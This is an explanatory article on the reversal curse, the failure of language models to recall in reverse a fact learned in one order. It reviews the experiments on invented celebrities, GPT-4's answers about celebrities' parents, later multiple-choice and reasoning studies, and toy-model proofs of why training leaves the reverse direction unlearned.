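# The reversal curse and other failures to use learned facts that persist as language models grow

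## How language models learn facts, and what it means for a failure to persist with size

The reversal curse is the failure of large language models to use a fact in the reverse of the order in which they learned it. A model that has learned from the sentence "A is B" can often supply B when given A, but when given B, it is no more likely to produce A than it would be by chance. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) and found it in both small and large models. Other researchers have found that a model that can repeat a fact may be unable to compare it with another, identify the person it describes, or combine it with a second fact unless it writes out the steps. Some of these failures have shrunk as models have grown, but others have not, at least in the tests run so far.

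### Training by prediction

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A model's size is roughly its number of weights, so a "175B" model has 175 billion. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

In pretraining, developers run a very large amount of text through the network and repeatedly adjust its weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes training on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, more selective dataset. Developers use it to turn the pretrained network into an assistant, and experimenters use it to put a particular fact into a model and study the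 effect.

Models of this kind are called autoregressive, because each prediction depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product with one factor per token:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

In P(B | A), the bar means "given". Take the invented sentence "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*", with the name as A and the film as B. The sentence's probability is the product of P(Daphne), P(Barrington | Daphne), P(directed | Daphne Barrington), and a factor for each word of the title given everything to its left. Every factor for the title is conditioned on the name, but none predicts the name from the title. Training on the sentence therefore raises P(B | A) and the probability that a text opens with this name, but it doesn't train the model to predict A from B. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026)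 likewise explain in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that the reverse question depends on a different conditional probability, which the forward sentence does not directly reinforce.

Training a model to predict B from A does not ensure that it can predict A from B, even though probability theory links the two. By the chain rule, P(A) · P(B | A) = P(B) · P(A | B), so anyone who knew the left side exactly, for every possible A, could calculate the right side. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem using a text of two tokens. Training maximizes log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₁). The network computes p(x₁ | x₂) from a different input, and nothing in that sum makes the result consistent with the other two terms. If x₁ is a name and x₂ is a film, calculating the name from the film would require the model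 to go through every name that might have appeared in its training data, work out how probable each one makes the film, and compare the results. Predicting the next token involves no such search. A text of n tokens can be predicted in n! possible orders (six for three tokens, 24 for four), and ordinary training uses one of them.

The algebra shows only that training does not directly optimize the reverse direction, P(A | B). Changes to the weights that raise P(B | A) might still raise P(A | B) as well, and only experiments can show whether they do.

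### Weights, context and written reasoning

A fact is in weights if the model learned it in training, and in context if it appears in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same one-way descriptions of invented celebrities through finetuning and in the prompt. After finetuning, its accuracy on reverse questions was near zero. With the whole set of descriptions in the prompt, accuracy was close to perfect. Berglund and colleagues had already seen this on a smaller scale with OpenAI's GPT-3, where even the 350-million-weight version reversed at least 96% of the statements in its prompt. So the models can reverse a fact in the prompt, but they can't retrieve a fact from their weights when the question runs in the opposite direction from the training text.

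The gap between putting facts in context and finetuning on them is sometimes smaller. When Lampinen and colleagues used comparisons between nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), putting the statements in context helped less. Finetuning alone also beat chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, perhaps because the model could reach the answer through related facts.

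Out-of-context reasoning is the use of information learned in training that does not appear in the prompt. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) contrast it with the ordinary case, in which the prompt contains an instruction, such as to answer in German, and the model only has to follow it. If the instruction appeared only in a training document about some chatbot, and the prompt merely refers to that chatbot, the model has to recall the instruction from its weights before it can comply.

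Written reasoning blurs this division. Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and any fact they write there is in context from then on. A model that cannot immediately name a film's director could, in principle, list some candidates and check each in the forward direction. *Thinking to Recall* (2026), by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, found that reasoning helps even with questions about a single fact, where there is nothing to work out, and that it lets models produce answers they would otherwise almost never reach. The paper attributes the gain to two mechanisms. The extra tokens allow the network to do more computation, regardless of what they mean, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Tests with and without reasoning therefore measure different abilities, and a score on one is a poor guide to the score on the other.

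### Invented facts and how to score them

Outsiders don't know how often a given fact appeared in a model's pretraining text, or in which order it was stated. If a model is given the name of an actor's mother and correctly names her son, it may have reversed a fact, or its training text may have stated the fact in that order. Experimenters avoid this problem by inventing facts that cannot have appeared in any model's pretraining text. Lampinen and colleagues replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in one dataset with made-up words. They also confirmed that a model without the finetuning scored near chance on their celebrity and nonsense-word tests. Invented facts can also be made independent of one another. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of imaginary people, with each person's birthplace, employer and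 other details chosen at random. No detail can be inferred from another, so a correct answer has to come from recall.

Training on a single wording of a fact is rarely enough for a model to learn it. Zucchet and colleagues separate memorization, which is tied to a particular wording, from knowledge, which survives a change of wording. A model can memorize the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" without knowing the fact. They therefore tested their models on each person using phrasings that had never appeared in training for that person. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work in which models could answer questions about a fact only if pretraining had presented it in several templates. In the chatbot experiments of *Taken out of context*, training on 300 copies of one description had almost no effect, while training on paraphrases of it worked. Berglund, Tong and colleagues therefore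 wrote 30 versions of each of their facts. In a reversal test, all the versions must keep the original order. If the original names the director before the film, a single paraphrase that names the film first would give the answer away.

The method is limited because a few thousand short documents about imaginary people are a poor substitute for the text of the internet. Berglund, Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they finetuned existing models because pretraining new ones is expensive.

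Exact-match accuracy, one of two measures that recur in this literature, is the share of questions on which the model's output is the expected string, usually with random sampling turned off. It is easy to understand but gives no credit for partly correct answers. Suppose that a name takes four tokens and that a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. The whole name then has a probability of about 0.06. If the probability of each token rises to 0.9, that of the whole name rises to 0.66. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a long failure followed by a sudden success. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the argument that many supposedly abrupt gains in ability are artifacts of this kind. Not all of them are. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports an addition task on which models that differed only in their random starting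 conditions still fell into separate clusters under a continuous measure.

In tests of the reversal curse, an accuracy of zero might hide partial learning, so researchers also compare the log-probability of the right answer with that of a random wrong one. If training on "A is B" had taught the model anything about the reverse direction, the right name should become more likely relative to the others long before it became the model's first choice. In one run on the largest GPT-3, Berglund, Tong and colleagues found an average log-probability of −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random one. Both correspond to roughly three chances in 100,000, and the difference is well within noise.

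The random name is included because a model can learn what answers generally look like without learning anything about the individual. Zucchet and colleagues take the same precaution with a "no knowledge" baseline, which is the best score a model can get if it has learned how common each birthplace is but not who was born where.

### What "persists at every scale" can mean

The claim that a failure persists at every scale can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

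The most modest claim is that performance showed no measurable improvement across the model sizes tested. Berglund, Tong and colleagues found this for GPT-3 from 350 million to 175 billion weights, a 500-fold range. The claim applies only to a particular range, training set and measure, and a small enough effect could go undetected. It also doesn't imply that size is useless for facts in general. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it within its original passage. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion versions of Google's Gemma 3, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%. However, a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts that the model had stored but could not produce when questioned, so larger models were not necessarily better at recalling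 what they had stored.

A bolder claim is that the newest models still fail, but this claim is about finished products and goes out of date. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, answering without reasoning first, got 82.9% of forward questions and 74% of reverse ones right, counting only facts it had stored. Reasoning cut the gap from about nine points to two. In a multiple-choice format, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones for any of the 13 models in the study. This failure is much milder than the zero scores in the synthetic tests, but the results should not be expected to match, because Wikipedia's facts also appear elsewhere, often in both orders. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, already have successors.

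The strongest claim is that the architecture makes success impossible. Kitouni and colleagues come close to this when they call the failure inherent in next-token prediction and say that scale can't fix it, though their claim is about the training objective, not the network. Finding no improvement with size, however often, can't prove impossibility, and one success is enough to refute it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report one in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They kept the usual architecture and objective, and added sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. A 1-billion-weight model went from almost no correct reversals to 50%, which is far from a cure but shows that success is possible.

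One of these claims can easily hold when another does not. If a developer's training text gave every fact in both orders, the developer could sell a model with no visible reversal failure, even though the model still could not reverse facts it learned in only one order. Each failure discussed below therefore needs a separate verdict on each of the three claims.

### Descriptions of an assistant

Most of these experiments test facts about imaginary celebrities, which matter less than what models learn from text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of writing about AI systems. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' scores for misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%, and the effect weakened but survived later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately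 use a similar effect. Before the usual finetuning for good conduct, they train a model on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, a statement of how it should behave. Two models with identical finetuning can end up with different values if those documents differed.

Descriptions can evidently shape behavior, but it is less clear how. *Taken out of context* uses a story to show why something must connect the two. Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He now knows this fact, but he won't act on it until he realizes that he may be Brad Pitt. He lacks self-locating knowledge, the knowledge that a description applies to oneself.

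Suppose a model's training text includes the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, and someone deploys the model as Pangolin. The model has to recall the description from the name, treat the name as its own, and reply in German rather than just state correctly that Pangolin does. If the prompt mentions only the company that makes Pangolin, the model must also recall which assistant that company makes. If the training text put the behavior first ("the assistant that answers in German is Pangolin"), getting from the name to the behavior requires recalling the fact in reverse. Unless the model reasons in writing, it has to do all of this before the first word of its reply. Which of these connections does ordinary training supply, and which does a model need before it behaves as described?

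## Invented celebrities and real parents: the experiments that established the reversal curse

Of these connections, recalling a fact in reverse is the easiest to test by itself because it takes only one fact and one question. Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland found the failure during the earlier experiments with chatbots described only in a model's training text. Berglund and colleagues, including both of them, then ran three experiments. In two, they finetuned models on invented material, so they knew the order in which the training text stated each fact. In the other, they asked models that were already trained about real celebrities and their parents, without knowing what the training text had contained.

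### Thirty facts in each order

GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions for the main experiment, and the team paired them at random. Each description fits only one person. For example, Daphne Barrington directed the virtual-reality film *A Journey Through Time*, and Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the world's first underwater symphony. Thirty of the facts always gave the name first, and thirty others always gave the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, though never within one document, to give the models a chance to learn that a fact stated in one order is usually also stated in the other. With 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order it appeared in, the training set had 3,600 short documents.

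The team finetuned GPT-3 at four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, and trained each size three times. They then questioned the models with prompts worded differently from the training documents, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly. The largest model scored as follows:

| Order in training | Asked for the description | Asked for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% (forward) | 0.0% (reverse) |
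| Description first | 0.1% (reverse) | 96.7% (forward) |

The two forward scores differ partly because a name is easier to reproduce exactly than a long description. The right-hand column shows that this difference in difficulty does not explain why the model fails the reverse questions. In both rows, the model gets a description and has to supply a name. It succeeds 96.7% of the time when the description came first in training, and never when the name came first.

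Zero is worse than guessing, since a model that picked one of the thirty names at random would be right 3.3% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues saw why when they repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Whatever the question, the finetuned model preferred names that it had learned to produce as answers. The name-first celebrities never appear as answers in training, so the model never chose the right name. Perhaps the model had learned the reverse link and this preference hid it.

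Log-probabilities can reveal such a hidden link. Berglund and colleagues compared them for the name-first facts in each of the 12 training runs, averaging over ten prompts for each fact:

| GPT-3 size | Correct name (three runs) | Random name (three runs) | p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | −10.69, −10.71, −11.12 | −10.54, −10.28, −10.15 | 0.77, 0.47, 0.15 |
| 1.3B | −10.31, −9.93, −11.43 | −9.32, −9.65, −10.98 | 0.11, 0.62, 0.43 |
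| 6.7B | −10.41, −10.56, −10.20 | −9.61, −10.00, −9.26 | 0.24, 0.32, 0.07 |
| 175B | −10.47, −19.49, −10.87 | −10.28, −18.79, −11.15 | 0.81, 0.66, 0.62 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect, and no run had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. A second test, which compares the whole spread of the values and not only the averages, also found no significant difference. In 11 of the 12 runs, the correct name was slightly less probable than the random one. The 12 runs are not independent, because they all used the same thirty facts, but they show no sign of partial learning.

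Judging from the p-values, most runs of the test could have detected a correct name that was three to five times as probable as a random one, but might have missed a smaller advantage. An effect of that size would still be tiny compared with the forward direction, where the model produces the right name almost every time. No advantage appears as the models grow, either. In one run of the largest model, every name was far less probable than in the other runs, but the drop was similar for correct and random names.

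### Attempts to rescue the reverse direction

The team wanted to show that training does not produce the reverse ability, but some other way of training might always have worked, so they looked for one. They trained the smallest GPT-3 with 20 combinations of learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and batch size (how many documents go into an update). They also tried 12 combinations on Llama-7B, from Meta's first Llama family, partly to check that the failure was not specific to GPT-3 or OpenAI's finetuning service. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero throughout. Including the thirty facts that appeared in both orders made no difference to the facts that appeared in one. Paraphrases made no difference either, although models in the chatbot experiments had needed them to use a description at all.

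The smallest GPT-3 also had 0.0% reverse accuracy after training on a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts in each group and 100 paraphrases of each. This run is weaker evidence than the main one because it is hard to tell how well the model had learned the facts it was supposed to reverse. Its forward accuracy was 99.9% for description-first facts but only 9.8% for name-first facts, perhaps because more varied phrasing makes exact matches rarer.

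The team also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains a short string of artificial tokens placed before the input. They trained Llama-7B this way on thirty phrasings of the single fact about Daphne Barrington. Afterwards, the description of her film made her name no more likely than descriptions of other people did.

All of these attempts used finetuning, which may not store facts the way pretraining does. Two other lines of work suggest that this difference doesn't explain the failure. Models trained from scratch on invented biographies fail in the same way, and a study by Roger Grosse and others, which Berglund and colleagues discuss, found a similar asymmetry in pretrained models of up to 52 billion weights. Grosse's team used influence functions, which estimate how much a given training example changes a model's output. When a model had to continue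 from A to B, examples in which A came before B had far more influence than examples in which B came first. Similarly, documents with the Mandarin before the English did little to help a model translate English into Mandarin. Influence functions rely on a series of approximations, and the models were private, but the method doesn't have the weaknesses of finetuning on made-up celebrities.

Another objection is that models are right not to reverse such sentences. "The apple is red" does not imply that red is the apple, because "is" only sometimes expresses identity. Jeon and colleagues therefore define the task through relations. If the training data states that A has relation R to B, a fair reverse question asks about the inverse relation, R⁻¹, which holds from B to A. For example, the inverse of "is the mother of" is "is the child of", and a model that simply swapped A and B would be wrong.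 The questions about invented celebrities meet this standard because each description belongs to exactly one person.

Even so, calling the result a failure of logic goes too far, as Berglund and colleagues partly concede. A language model learns to predict what people write, so it could have drawn the inference without expressing it. The paper's more careful claim is that the model misses a statistical pattern. People vary the order of what they say, so a text collection that contains "A is B" is more likely to contain "B is A". A sentence that puts a description before its matching name should therefore be more common than one that puts a description before a name chosen at random. A model that had learned this pattern would assign the reversed sentence a higher probability after training on the original. GPT-3 did not, even with thirty examples of the pattern in its finetuning data.

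Models can reverse facts given in the prompt, which makes their failure to reverse facts stored in their weights more striking. The original test of reversal in the prompt was easy, however. The prompt held three worked examples and one statement, and a model could answer by copying the name in that statement. Lampinen and colleagues' near-perfect score came from a harder version, with the whole dataset in the prompt and the wrong answers drawn from other celebrities. Older models do worse. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, with a sentence that established who was whose father, followed by the beginning of a sentence that reversed the relation. Even after pretraining on web text, GPT-2 strongly preferred the wrong name. Language models thus acquired the ability to reverse facts in the prompt as they improved, while their ability to reverse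 facts stored in weights did not improve across the sizes of GPT-3.

### Instructions with the answer first

A second finetuning experiment tested behavior instead of facts, using 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". One training set gave the pairs as instructions with the question first, in the form "answer [question] with [answer]". The other put the answer first, in the form "answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the pairs, each training set also contained the question followed directly by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. The model was then asked the remaining 100 questions with no instruction in the prompt.

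Berglund and colleagues ran this on Llama-1 models of 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, five times each. Every size answered more than 80% of the held-out questions as instructed when the instructions put the question first, but less than 7% when they put the answer first. Accuracy on the answer-first set varied between 0% and 7% during training, with no trend. A few correct answers are expected by luck, because a model that replies with some trained answer on the right topic will occasionally give the correct one.

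Here the models had to act on an instruction that was not in the prompt, rather than just recite a fact. They could do so if the trigger had come before the response in training. The order mattered as much for following an instruction as for recalling who directed a film.

### Tom Cruise's mother

The paper's best-known example comes from the experiment without finetuning. GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer when asked who Tom Cruise's mother is, but it could not name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

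To see how common this was, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It could name a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. For each pair, they then asked for a child of the parent, and GPT-4 named the celebrity 33% of the time. They asked each question ten times with random sampling and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up even once. This generous scoring gave the model more chances to name the celebrity when the parent also had less famous children.

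The note to a chart in the paper also gives a figure of 28% for the same reverse questions. This is presumably GPT-4's average share of correct answers over the ten attempts, which is the measure the chart shows for chat models. The two figures are compatible, because that average cannot exceed the share of questions answered correctly at least once.

The often-quoted figures of 79% and 33% have different bases. The 79% covers all the parents the team asked about, while the 33% covers only those GPT-4 had already named. GPT-4's forward accuracy on those pairs is therefore 100% by construction. Choosing questions because a model can answer them in one direction almost guarantees that it will do worse in the other. For this reason, the team left GPT-4 out of the chart, which compares GPT-3.5 and the Llama-1 models. The team had not used these models to select the pairs, and all of them were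 much better at naming the parent than the child.

GPT-4 might also have withheld answers it could have given. OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, and a film star's mother is more of a private individual than the star is. The prompt could have encouraged GPT-4 to withhold answers, since one of its three worked examples was a question about somebody's mother with the answer "I don't know". Berglund and colleagues raised the privacy concern themselves and therefore tested the Llama-1 base models, which had not been trained to behave as assistants. They found a gap there too. They also warn that slight changes to the prompt could raise GPT-4's score.

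The hardest objection to answer is that the two questions are not equally difficult. "Tom Cruise" identifies one famous man, and naming his mother means recalling a detail about him. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" could be any of several women, none of them famous, and the answer requires working out which one has a celebrated child. People who know the star well might do badly on the second question too. Reciting the alphabet backwards is slow, and psychologists have repeatedly found backward recall harder than forward recall. Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as the zero accuracy they found with invented celebrities, but the drop to 33% on real ones is much less clearly unlike human memory.

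*How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*, a set of instructions posted online, makes the procedure slightly stricter. It recommends minor celebrities whose surname differs from their parent's, so that the parent's name doesn't reveal half the answer. The tester first checks that the model knows who the parent is, then asks for the child in a separate conversation where the child's name never appears, so the model can't copy the answer from earlier text. These precautions remove some clues but don't make the two questions equally hard.

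We can't tell from the questions about real celebrities what GPT-4 was trained on. Berglund and colleagues suppose that the web contains far more sentences of the form "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" than of the form "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", which would make the result a natural case of the reversal curse. That is plausible, but nobody counted the sentences. The team questioned GPT-4 but didn't finetune it. Their controlled evidence covers only GPT-3 and Llama-1, and they call their conclusions about real celebrities tentative.

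### Passing when the answer is on the page

Later work extended the controlled evidence to newer models, and in doing so turned up an odd exception. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, finetuned chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral families on the same invented celebrities, leaving out the group that appeared in both orders. They then asked two kinds of question. Open questions required the model to produce the answer, and the score was the share of the correct answer's words that the response contained. Multiple-choice questions offered four options, all taken from celebrities whose facts had the same order in training, so guessing would score 25%. Here are the results for a mid-sized and a large model:

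| Order in training and answer wanted | Llama 2 13B, open | Llama 2 13B, multiple choice | Llama 3 70B, open | Llama 3 70B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first, description wanted (forward) | 95.6% | 66.8% | 94.8% | 76.0% |
| Name first, name wanted (reverse) | 2.2% | 70.3% | 3.3% | 65.7% |
| Description first, name wanted (forward) | 91.0% | 27.8% | 95.8% | 26.7% |
| Description first, description wanted (reverse) | 5.7% | 25.5% | 5.5% | 24.1% |

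The open questions reproduce the reversal curse, including in a 70-billion-weight model from 2024. But when the same models were given four names to choose from, they matched Daphne Barrington to her film about two-thirds of the time, though they could not name her when asked openly. With description-first facts, a model that could answer an open question about who composed *Abyssal Melodies* did no better than guessing when Uriah Hawthorne's name was one of the options. The other five models of 7 to 13 billion weights showed the same pattern.

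Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the models stored the link between name and description only in the direction they were trained in. This is a narrower reading than their own conclusion, that the models grasp that the two belong together but can't recall backwards. When "Daphne Barrington" is among the options, a model can go from the name to the film, as it was trained to, and check the film against the question. When training put the description first, the model can't use a name in the options this way, because going from the name to the description is the untrained direction. If the models had stored a link that worked both ways, they should have passed both kinds of multiple-choice question.

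This explanation requires the models to start from the names, even when starting from the description would work. Lin and colleagues call this tendency a thinking bias. To test for it, they asked four of the finetuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The fact had a name as its subject in at least 70% of cases under every condition, and usually in more than 90%. The original chat models did the same in over 90% of cases when asked about real celebrities.

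They also looked inside the network, at attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each layer they computed a saliency score,

I = | Σₕ Aₕ ⊙ ∂L/∂Aₕ |,

where Aₕ holds the attention weights of one of the layer's parallel units, L is the prediction error, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. A connection scores highly if it is both strong and important to the error. In the middle and later layers of Llama 2, the connections from the names to the answer scored higher than those from the descriptions, regardless of which stood closer to the answer.

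Writing out a fact before answering did not fix the problem. It raised accuracy on forward multiple-choice questions about name-first facts, from 66.8% to 96.0% for Llama 2 13B. But it lowered accuracy on the reversed questions in all four models, from 70.3% to 48.9% for Llama 2 13B. One response to a description-first question suggests how this chain of thought can lead to a wrong answer. The model matched the description in the question to the wrong option, writing that Xavier Pendleton was the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and then chose him for that reason.

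The preference for names may come from ordinary prose. Lin and colleagues found that the name was the subject in 76.9% of a sample of Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name. They did not train a model on text with a different balance, so the causal link is a conjecture. Length does not seem to be the reason, since replacing the names with ones about as long as the descriptions left the pattern intact. Invented novels gave a similar result. Models passed the multiple-choice test only when the title had come before the plot.

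Attempts to train the bias away mostly failed. Training on description-first facts for 20 passes through the data instead of 3 left multiple-choice accuracy at chance. Practice questions helped with the celebrities they covered but hardly at all with others. A change to the training objective restored performance on open reverse questions but did little for multiple-choice ones, so fixing one failure does not necessarily fix the other.

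The same caution applies to real facts. Calderon and colleagues found no reversal gap when they tested these with multiple-choice questions, and nine of their 13 models did better on the reverse questions. They infer that the models hold the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But the answer to each reverse question is whatever came first in the source text, and it appears among the options. A model could again reach the right choice by recalling forward from each option in turn.

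### Newer models, with and without written reasoning

Calderon and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of forward and reverse questions on models from 2025 and early 2026. It avoided several weaknesses of the celebrity test. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote a forward and a reverse question for each, in two phrasings. They added detail where a plain reversal would have several correct answers. For example, several films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question asking for one of them also names its director. They used web search to find and remove questions with more than one defensible answer. Each model answered every question eight times, without search or other tools, and had to be right more often than wrong on both phrasings.

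Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse; the exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 still had a gap of nine points, but this is small compared with the celebrity result, which suggests that unequal difficulty and the choice of pairs accounted for part of the celebrity gap. When the larger models failed on a fact, the most common pattern, making up 40% to 50% of failures, was that they could answer in the forward direction but not in reverse.

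Written reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones, and it narrowed the gap between the two in nine of the 13 models. The exceptions were mostly Google's small Gemma 3 models, which reason only when the prompt asks them to. As with GPT-4, though, these models only answered questions, so a small gap could mean either that newer models reverse facts better or that they were trained on more facts stated in both directions.

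Finetuning on invented facts can separate these possibilities, and the results so far favor the second. The 1-billion-weight Llama model that Ma and colleagues finetuned in 2026 gave almost no correct reversals before they changed its training data. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen ran the most informative recent experiment, reported in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026). They finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one model with no reverse gap on Wikipedia facts, on 120 of the invented celebrities: 30 in both orders, 60 with the name first and 30 with the description first.

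The model's habit of never saying certain names had made the earlier scores of zero hard to interpret, so they also added training examples that asked it to output a name chosen at random from all 120, with no description attached. This gave the model practice producing every celebrity's name. It still failed the reverse questions when it answered directly, and giving it up to 16 attempts at each question brought no improvement. The failure therefore occurs even when the model has been trained to say the right name.

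Chaudhry and colleagues then trained the model to reason about what it had learned, using a few sample chains of thought written by a stronger model, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They trained on 30 of the 60 name-first celebrities and tested on the other 30. The trained model did clearly better than direct answering, and its written reasoning shows how. When asked for the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, it went through the celebrities one at a time until a description fit, recalling that Cassidy Hammond was an architect, Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards, Tyler Oakridge walked on Mars, and so on. Each step goes from a name to a description, the direction in which the model learned the facts, so the model never reverses them.

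Such a search fails if the right name never comes up as a candidate or if the model misremembers what that person did. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the model checked candidates unreliably. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, and although more attempts helped, the model did much better with the facts in its prompt. The search also covered only 120 people. Listing candidates is far less promising when the answer could be anyone mentioned on the internet, unless the question narrows the field.

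A second dataset in the study described invented categories with made-up names, arranged in a hierarchy, like a taxonomy of animals and their properties. The model trained to reason did well on reversals it could work out by combining other facts. On strict reversals, which it could solve only by turning the trained statement around, it did much worse than with the facts in context. This held for a set of categories left out of the reasoning training, so the shortfall is unlikely to reflect a quirk of the celebrity data.

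Gemini 2.5 Flash was already an older and smaller model when the study appeared. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled test of this kind on the strongest current models, with or without a chain of thought. Nobody appears to have published a reversal test that lets the model search the web, either. Such a test would measure something different, because once a search returns the right page, the model can read the fact in its context instead of recalling it.

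## Why learning a fact in one order leaves the other order unlearned

In these experiments, training improved performance in the forward direction but did not change it in the reverse direction. The same thing happens in a model small enough to work out by hand.

### A model with sixteen weights

Take a language with four tokens, A, B, C and D, and a model that predicts each token from the one before it. Its weights are a table of scores, W[x, y], where a higher score makes y more likely to follow x. The softmax function turns each row of scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

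P(y | x) = exp(W[x, y]) / Σᵥ exp(W[x, v])

All the scores start at zero, so every prediction has a probability of 0.25. Training on "A then B" means lowering the loss, −log P(B | A), which depends only on row A. One gradient step of size 1 adds 1 − P(B | A) to the score for B and subtracts P(y | A) from the score for each other token y:

| Current token | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Score for D |
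|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P(B | A) is now e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25), or about 0.48. P(A | B) is still 0.25 because the step did not change row B. After thousands more steps, P(B | A) would be close to 1 and P(A | B) would still be exactly 0.25. Given B, the model assigns A no higher probability than C or D, just as GPT-3 assigned the correct celebrity's name no higher probability than a random one. Adding "C then D" and "D then C" to the training data would not raise P(A | B), since those sentences change only rows C and D.

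### What shared weights could have changed

Transformers such as GPT-3 and Llama represent each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and run all the embeddings through the same weights, whereas the table keeps a separate row of predictions for each token. A training step that teaches a transformer what follows A therefore also changes what it predicts after B, so it might also learn the reverse order, which the table could not.

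Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analyzed a very simple model with this property. Here x and y are embeddings of d numbers each, and a single shared matrix Θ produces every score:

score(y | x) = xᵀΘy

A gradient step of size η on "x then y" adds η·x(y − v̄)ᵀ to Θ, where v̄ is the average of all embeddings, weighted by the model's current predictions. Early in training, with a large vocabulary, v̄ is close to zero, so the forward score rises by about η(x·x)(y·y) and the reverse score by about η(x·y)².

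The product x·y measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is zero if they are perpendicular, and the model then behaves exactly like the table. Random embeddings of length 1 are nearly perpendicular, with (x·y)² averaging 1/d. At d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the reverse score would gain roughly a thousandth of what the forward score gains. The scores of wrong answers would change by about as much as the reverse score.

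Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove that this spillover stays small throughout training. Their training set contains many pairs, all but one of them in both orders, and the test is the one missing reversal. If d is large enough, then with high probability, at every time t,

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

where L is the training loss, L_rev is the loss on the missing reversal, and ε is a number that can be as close to zero as one likes, at the price of a larger d. With ε = 0.01, training could cut L to a thousandth of its starting value and L_rev would still be at least 93% of its own. The theorem also covers a pretrained model that already handles reversal for other pairs. Knowing that such facts are reversible does not help it with a new one.

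They prove a similar result for a transformer with one layer. The probability of the trained direction approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse never rises above 1/M, the chance of picking the right token at random from a vocabulary of M tokens. The proof assumes that each entity is a single token, the weights start at zero, and the embeddings are effectively perpendicular. These are strong assumptions, and they make this transformer nearly equivalent to the table of scores.

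Ma and colleagues reach the same conclusion by analyzing the weights that training tends toward. Many settings of the weights fit a set of forward facts, and gradient descent tends toward the smallest ones that still separate right answers from wrong ones by a fixed margin. In their simplified transformer, that solution has zeros throughout the block of weights that would hold the reverse facts, so the right name and every wrong name get the same score on a reversed question. The zeros come from training on forward facts alone, and different data can lead to a different solution, which is how adding sentences of the form "The name of Alice is Alice" could have an effect.

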